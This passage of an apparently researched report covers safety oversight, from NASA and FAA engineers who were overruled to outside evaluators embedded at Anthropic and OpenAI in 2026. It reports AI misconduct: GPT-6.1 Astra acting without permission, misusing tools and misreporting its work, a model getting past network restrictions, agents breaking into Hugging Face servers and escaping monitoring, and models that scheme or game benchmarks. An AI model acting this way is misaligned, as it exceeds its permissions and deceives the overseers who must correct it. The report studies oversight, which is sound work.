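The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority that could resist this kind of pressure. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick). According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the technical standards and be the only body that could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Its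 funding would come from NASA headquarters rather than the shuttle programme.

The powers over exceptions and anomalies may matter more than the power to stop a launch, because a manager who can't overrule a failed test may still be able to lower the pass mark or reclassify the failure as normal. Under the board's model, an independent body would have had to approve a change like the one Anthropic made to its warning level in the virology trial.

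The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised shuttle managers and engineers for deferring to layers of cumbersome regulations instead of the fundamentals of safety. An earlier commission had warned NASA after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, describing a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. According to Warwick, NASA then cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

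The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the new authority before shuttles flew again, so that the reform would be harder to abandon. NASA's new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching Discovery because more foam might come loose. The head of NASA overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. The two officials had recorded their objection but didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered at the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged.

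The reform therefore gave safety officials a formal vote and a record of their dissent, but the head of the agency still made the final decision. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a shuttle. However, it had flown 87 without a loss between Challenger and Columbia, so the later record is weak evidence that the reform made launches safer.

At the FAA, specialists had a formal process for objecting but no power to decide. Regulations require manufacturers to minimise the danger from an engine that breaks apart, because fragments can cut the controls. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that it would look again at the 737's flight controls if later versions had new or more powerful engines. The 737 MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the rudder cable complied without having to redesign it.

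At least six FAA specialists refused to agree to the proposal, which led to a formal review. A panel of four engineers and two managers concluded that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board accepted that conclusion. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all the rules, and the FAA approved the aircraft, although at least 18 officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended otherwise.

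Much of this account comes from G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who sat on the oversight board and disagreed with the outcome. The rudder cable played no part in the two crashes, so the crashes don't show that the specialists were right about it. The 787's lithium batteries are a better example of the harm done by overruling a specialist. Collins testified that an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing them in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who didn't enclose the batteries. After two incidents involving smoke and fire in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a vented steel container.

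Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists, who can be wrong or may give too little weight to other risks. The committee accepted that FAA managers had the right to overrule specialists, but objected that they had overruled 18 people without persuasively answering their concerns. A company that requires written replies to objections should therefore require those replies to address the technical argument. Otherwise a manager could reply only that everyone followed the procedure.

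### Staff, computing and status

In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers tested a system defended by seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A small team may need only one good attack to expose a weakness, but persuading people is harder when they are more senior and outnumber you. One participant said that the size of the defending blue team put his team under social pressure throughout internal tests.

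The FAA faced a similar imbalance. An international review found that the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 representatives. As a result, the FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing and had less direct knowledge of the aircraft. Understaffing can therefore reduce a team's influence even if nobody tries to exclude it.

Tools can partly make up for a lack of people. One participant in the Chinese study needed large amounts of convincing false information to attack a model, and used ChatGPT to rewrite each item many times. His colleagues adopted the method, and he said the red team then began to lead exercises that the blue team had previously led. Eleven of the 15 participants, however, hoped for useful automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which some considered inaccurate or poorly suited to their work.

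Companies also gave some of this work to people who could not easily refuse it. A woman at an online shopping company said that managers had gradually moved the reviewing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. Several participants said their employers offered no psychological support. This is first of all a problem for the workers, but it also affects the team's influence, because if experienced testers leave or ask for other work, the people presenting the findings will usually be new and junior.

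### Whether objecting does any good

AI ethics staff in technology companies faced many of the same difficulties a few years earlier. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed such workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found that companies' practices often didn't match their stated policies. The staff, whom the researchers call "ethics entrepreneurs", had little formal power and had to win support through personal influence. Anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk, which could be greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

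Ren and colleagues summarise three obstacles from that study. Staff had to defend ethical concerns against launch deadlines, express them in numbers because the companies relied on metrics, and rebuild their relationships whenever the company reorganised its teams. Many developers have since adopted written safety policies and capability thresholds, which should help with the first two. A reorganisation can still remove the colleagues through whom a specialist had influence, as happened on the Norwegian railways.

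Protecting people from punishment isn't enough to get them to report concerns if they think nobody will listen. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed that the FAA wouldn't address such concerns, and so didn't report them. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be better. Still, the gap between the two answers suggests that a company should ask its evaluators both whether they are comfortable reporting concerns and whether they expect the company to address them.

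In December 2020, Congress passed a law to protect Boeing's representatives. It gave the FAA more control over their appointment and banned managers from interfering with their work. Enforcement has been uneven. The US transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2024) reported that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its handling of allegations of undue pressure. It also reported that FAA managers had started a request to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing that such allegations were being investigated. At a US Senate hearing, a senator recalled that an expert panel had found a disconnect between senior leaders and frontline employees.

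The FAA took back some of the work. It added inspectors after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, and its administrator told Congress that the agency now issued the final certificates for new aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Bicameral Spotlight on Boeing and the FAA*. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegation in May 2025 and, after months of review, has since let the company issue certificates again. In January 2026 the inspector general still listed balancing compliance with collaboration among the FAA's main challenges (AIN (2026)). The reforms had changed who signed the certificates more than once, but had not settled how far the FAA should rely on Boeing's staff seven years after the second crash.

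### Fixed lists and specialists' habits

A team with official backing can still have little influence over what it tests. One participant in the Chinese study, an outside expert in crisis management, tested a government chatbot using a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. His task was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot used any of the terms. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team checked part of a similar list, and they discussed only their assigned words.

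A banned word on such a list probably gets attention, because the company could face a penalty. But the list reflects what the authorities want to keep out of public discussion, which isn't the same as what would harm users. Companies may also do only what the rules demand. An engineer at the online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, to avoid being the least. Ren and colleagues attribute this to regulators punishing only the worst offenders.

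Giving specialists more influence doesn't always improve a product. One participant, who worked on a therapy chatbot, had invited psychologists to help design and test it. They suggested standard psychological scales, which are questionnaires for assessing things like depression or anxiety. The participant considered the scales sound, but said that users were confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them. Long questionnaires made some users impatient or anxious, so the developers shortened them. The psychologists knew how to use the scales with patients but were unfamiliar with how generative AI works.

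This finding should make evaluators cautious about assuming that a specialist's usual methods will work in a new setting. But it rests on one engineer's account of his own company's product, without figures on how users responded. Shortening a questionnaire can also change what it measures, and a psychologist could check for this better than a software engineer. The company still depended on specialists for the most serious cases, and arranged for a counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress.

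### Safety bodies inside AI companies

Several AI companies now have formal procedures for bringing safety assessments to their leaders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive together decided which safeguards Claude Opus 4.6 required. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept them. OpenAI had also said in September 2024 that a board committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

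These positions are closer to the decision than the ones Ali and colleagues described, but in both companies an executive who also wants the product to succeed can usually reject the internal advice. A board committee is harder for executives to overrule, but it depends on them and their staff for information, so it could have the same problem the FAA's specialists had with MCAS.

A team can also lose its standing quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its work into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come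 second to products.

Leike was criticising an employer he had just left, and his team did research instead of approving releases, so the case is only partly comparable to that of an evaluation team. Still, the team closed within a year, even though a co-founder of the company helped lead it and the company had publicly promised it resources. Anyone assessing a safety team should therefore find out how much computing power it has received, as well as how much the company has promised.

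### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (Rai, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Large developers rarely cancel a planned release over safety.

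OpenAI's safety team had found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The newspaper adds that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify them.

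The measurements probably gave the safety team's concerns more weight. If testers had only said that the new model seemed less honest, managers could have replied that this was a matter of taste, or that users would get used to it. It is harder to dismiss a test on which the new model scored worse than the previous one. The previous model's score also serves as a standard, since a company that considered the old model barely acceptable would struggle to defend a worse one. The ethics staff in the earlier study often lacked such numbers.

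The decision depended on judgement as well as the results. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up partway through. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. Someone had to judge that the loss of control mattered more than the gain in persistence. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the news reports don't give a numerical pass mark or identify who made the final decision.

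OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Eight days before the announcement, a different model had got past network restrictions during training, and the company had paused much of its work with its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently supported calls for slower AI development. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been embarrassing, whatever form the evidence took. OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it would have by abandoning it, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and Digital Trends reports that it will continue to refine the underlying model.

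In other organisations, strong evidence wasn't enough. The tester who paused the weather sensors had proved the fault, and his leaders stopped the test. The FAA's rudder specialists had a formal finding from an expert panel, and a manager set it aside. An outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had released earlier models despite similar declines in their safety scores to learn how much weight it gives to measurements. It would also help to know whether the company had ever held back a model because specialists were still worried about it, even though it had passed its tests.

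## How outside evaluators gain access and keep their independence

Outside evaluators need a company's cooperation at almost every stage of their work. The company has to invite them, show them its models and records, and give them enough time. For example, OpenAI would have to open its records for outsiders to learn whether it had released earlier models despite worse safety scores. Evaluators also need someone to fund the work. The company usually has some control over what they publish, and it decides whether to invite them again.

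In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work on their premises. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, can see much more than someone who tests a finished model from outside the company. But the embedded evaluator also has more to negotiate, and more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

### How each condition can affect the findings

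A company that picks its own evaluators can influence the results without asking anyone to alter a report. Suppose ten equally careful groups assess the same model, the evidence is ambiguous, and five of them find the risk acceptable. If the company invites back only those five, the next reports will be more reassuring, even though every evaluator has been honest.

Access determines which faults evaluators can find. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received in training and the developer's response to warning signs. For example, a developer might notice a model deceiving its testers, retrain it until the deception no longer appeared, and then release it. An evaluator who saw only the released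 version would have no reason to suspect that the deception might remain.

Limited time restricts how far evaluators can follow a lead. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks for its first assessment inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The lab may ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A request that took two weeks to settle would use up a third of the time.

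An evaluator that charges no fee can still benefit financially from AI companies. METR runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which also helps with its own research and engineering.

The hope of future access may be the influence on an evaluator's conclusions that readers find hardest to detect. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be negotiating that assessment while it writes its first report. Transluce has some protection because it has editorial control and takes no money from OpenAI, but it could still lose the deeper access it wants if the report is harsh.

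### From tests before release to work inside the company

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence for them. At the time, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Such a test can reveal that a model gives dangerous answers, but it can't show how a company's own AI agents behaved on its internal systems months earlier.

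In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let researchers from both groups examine internal records of the incident. METR took no payment and released a detailed report in late August.

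That summer METR and Redwood also tested a more limited arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and the laptops they used never left the building.

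OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, of which the public saw a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything it redacted, so readers can't tell how much is missing. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

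On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Microsoft's chief executive welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

AI companies may also want to limit access for commercial reasons, even if they have no safety problem to hide. CNA reports that they worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Someone who has seen how several companies train their models would be valuable to any of them.

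### What the AI Evaluator Forum asked for

On 18 September the evaluators' industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) addresses all companies that build the most capable AI models and sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest.
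- Companies embed several organisations, each with deep technical expertise relevant to the risk it examines.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on continued funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable assessments.

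The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and leaders of other groups that companies might invite as evaluators, so they are asking for a larger role for their own field. But they accept limits on that role, such as a ban on payments that depend on their findings, and they describe embedded evaluation as a supplement to public transparency.

The Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and covers evaluations in general. Besides disclosure, it includes a provision that the developer did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers can learn from such a disclosure that an evaluator had poor access, but a company still has to agree to provide better access.

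### What Anthropic and OpenAI provided

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level, where six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools.

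Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority, because a bank can't refuse its regulator's inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, gives details of its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

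The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms at the two companies.

| | The Forum's letter | METR embedded at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior staff doing comparable assessments | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, evaluations and records |
| Talking to employees | Candid, one-to-one | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff |
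| Redactions | Only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information; Transluce also can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Explaining the limits | Openness about access and terms | METR can describe redactions and dispute them | Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

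OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

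Both sides have a point, because a first phase can reasonably be narrow, but Altman had promised "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), known as thezvi, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet that promise. Transluce's terms meet part of the letter's condition on openness. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disagreements directly to the committee.

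### What redaction leaves for readers

A METR assessment from the same autumn shows how much publication terms matter. METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using employee interviews and internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This work began before the embedded programme, under different terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

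Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which they couldn't have known from the summary of the OpenAI pilot. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

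Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If METR is right that acceleration is dangerous, the second concern is reasonable. But the same redaction can serve both safety and the company's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

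Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still publish an inconvenient conclusion, though one case can't show how often evaluators withhold such conclusions.

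### Assessments built around claims

Evaluators with good access can still produce a vague report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this new access useful. One way is to begin with a specific claim that the evidence could contradict. OpenAI recommends in its principles for third-party evaluations that reports state which claim an evaluation was designed to test.

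Apollo Research's pilot follows this design. It concerns subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
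- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims need different evidence. One confirmed attempt in the company's records would refute the claim about internal use. Finding no attempts would support that claim only if the monitoring could have detected one, which depends on the claim about detectable reasoning. A reader who doubts the overall conclusion can therefore say which claim seems weak. Apollo will also report questions it could not assess.

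Whoever chooses the claims still decides which risks the evaluators examine, so a dangerous behaviour that nobody has turned into a claim may receive no attention. METR has more freedom in its assessment at OpenAI. The company selected the training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready to verify claims. She argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to game them. On this view, evaluators who say they have "verified" a claim could give readers too much confidence. Apollo's approach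 is still useful if it makes it easier to see where the uncertainty lies, but its conclusions will depend on judgement as well as test results.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment on the same day the Forum published its letter. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

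Anthropic partnered with Accenture mainly because Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries and so understands how organisations use it in practice. An evaluator with that experience might notice risks that a research group would miss, such as an employee giving an AI agent far more access than its task requires. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

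The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also explained that it would pay for the work itself because the task was important and urgent, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Forum's condition rules out payment that depends on the findings, so a fixed fee would be acceptable. However, the hope of a renewed contract could influence evaluators in a similar way to a bonus for favourable findings.

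The condition on "other significant commercial business" is harder to satisfy. Accenture sells advice on deploying AI. If it earns a substantial amount by installing Anthropic's models for clients, it has the kind of relationship the signatories wanted to exclude. A report that put customers off those models could then cost Accenture more than the evaluation contract was worth. The letter doesn't define "significant", so a company could argue that such a loss would be too small to matter to a large consulting firm.

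Accenture's experience, which Anthropic values, comes from the same business that creates the possible conflict of interest. Norwegian shipping had a similar problem, because the firms that certified safety management systems also sold advice on developing them. Anthropic can rely less on one firm by comparing Accenture's findings with those of METR, which takes no fee. The comparison would help only where both examined the same question, and readers would need to see any disagreement.

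Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. How much Accenture helps with this will depend partly on what it publishes. Anthropic noted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was also involved in that investigation.

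Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ, Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

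OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Associated Press reports. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI gave no further details publicly. Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

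Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. Someone who briefs evaluators handles sensitive information all the time, so a breach of policy is possible, but it would also be easy for an employer to find one if it wanted a pretext. Either way, seeing the main contact for an outside investigation lose his job may make other employees more careful when an evaluator asks them a question.

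In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three warned of this effect on their former colleagues and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it included METR among its assessors in November. Korbak was still not satisfied with the new programme. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio.

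OpenAI's November rules make it clearer which employees may speak to Apollo's assessors, but they give the company more control over these conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. The rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, but a request for confirmation might reveal who had talked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

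### Criticism of the evaluators' own independence

Evaluators may share interests with AI companies even if those companies pay them nothing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the Forum's twelve member organisations and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic organisation.

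Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies. His evidence is about connections, and he doesn't show that a funder changed a particular finding. He says his criticism is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, not individuals' motives. He uses METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

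People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its conflict-of-interest rules have serious gaps. The checklist's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is considering a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

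One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but "No" was still the correct answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of these discussions because METR disclosed them. A less open evaluator could have given the same truthful answer and disclosed nothing more.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor of the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He notes that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks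 much like contract work, partly because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The Forum could easily close some of these gaps by making the employment question cover a period of several years and by asking about job offers. Some evaluators already have additional rules. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses part of the criticism but not the part about investors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

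Stricter rules could leave too few evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. AI companies employ many of the people who know how to test these systems, so a long ban on former employees would remove useful experience along with possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences evaluators. Disclosure would do little about this, because every evaluator who hopes to return is in the same position. The problem could be reduced if a funder or public body, rather than the company, chose the evaluators.

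### Whether domain specialists have a place

Domain specialists from outside AI could increase the supply of evaluators. A hospital pharmacist is less likely than a machine-learning researcher to want a job at an AI company, though she may have other conflicts of interest, such as a hospital's contract for medical software. In its letter, the Forum asks for different viewpoints and for expertise relevant to each priority risk, which could include hers. But it refers to "technical" expertise and doesn't name medicine, biology or any other field.

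Most of the signatories work on AI or technology policy, with a few exceptions such as a professor who co-directs a centre on technology and brain development. Anthropic says an evaluator needs, among other things, expertise in assessing the most capable models, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong. A virologist would rarely have that expertise, so she would probably have to work through an organisation that does.

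According to ITPro, OpenAI's first four assessors will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, how training affects behaviour, and whether the company's own evaluations and monitoring are good enough. These questions are mainly about AI, and a physician would have little to add to most of them. A network security engineer could contribute more, since METR and Redwood's pilot found ways for agents to escape monitoring and bypass security restrictions.

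A physician would be more useful to an embedded team if it examined how a company handles medical harm. She could read the complaints the company has received about bad medical advice, see which ones it dismissed and question the staff who made those decisions. Outside testers can't easily do this, because they see the model's answers but not the complaints. However, Apollo's pilot requires months inside the company, which could rule out someone who treats patients. Evaluators could instead bring a physician in for particular cases, as long as the company let her see confidential material.

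Accenture may bring some practical knowledge of AI in hospitals and other workplaces, but that knowledge would be second-hand. A consultant who helps a hospital install an AI system knows what the managers wanted from it, but the nurse who uses it every night is the one who notices when an answer doesn't fit the patient. Accenture could pass on such observations if its evaluators spoke to users like her and had room for their accounts in the reports.

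SecureBio, with its virologists, is the clearest example of domain specialists in these arrangements, yet UA.News places it at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Some control over what SecureBio publishes is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a virus could be dangerous. The Forum's letter would allow redactions for public safety. Anthropic's rule is broader, so a SecureBio virologist who disagreed with the company's assessment would need Anthropic's permission to publish even a harmless account of her reasons.

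## How laws and standards define a qualified assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators. A law can take that choice away and so give formal authority to a profession, as in financial auditing. In many countries, the law requires large companies to hire a licensed accountant to audit their accounts. An economist without the licence can't sign the audit opinion, even if she understands the company well, and a bad opinion can deter lenders.

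The table covers the main rules that apply, or may soon apply, to developers of the most capable AI models. For each rule, it briefly states what someone must assess, who does it, what qualification they need, and what happens after a bad finding. These details help to show how much authority the rule gives and to whom.

| Rule | What | Who | Qualification | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
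| EU Code of Practice | A model's systemic risks | The developer and usually an outside evaluator | Knowledge of the risk and skill in testing models | The developer must make the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | An independent auditor, every year | Competence, including in frontier AI safety | Publication and possible civil penalties |
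| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | A registered auditor | A team with the necessary skills, or an accountancy licence | The auditor tells the company how to fix the problem |
| California SB 813 | The risks of an AI system | A designated organisation, if a company hires one | Criteria due by 2028 | A court may consider the audit |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An external auditor | None in law | No legal penalty |
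| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Compliance, and for the largest companies whether safeguards are adequate | An auditor and a licensed verifier | Competence in frontier AI safety; a licence for verifiers | Recommended corrections and, in an emergency, a government order |

### The European code

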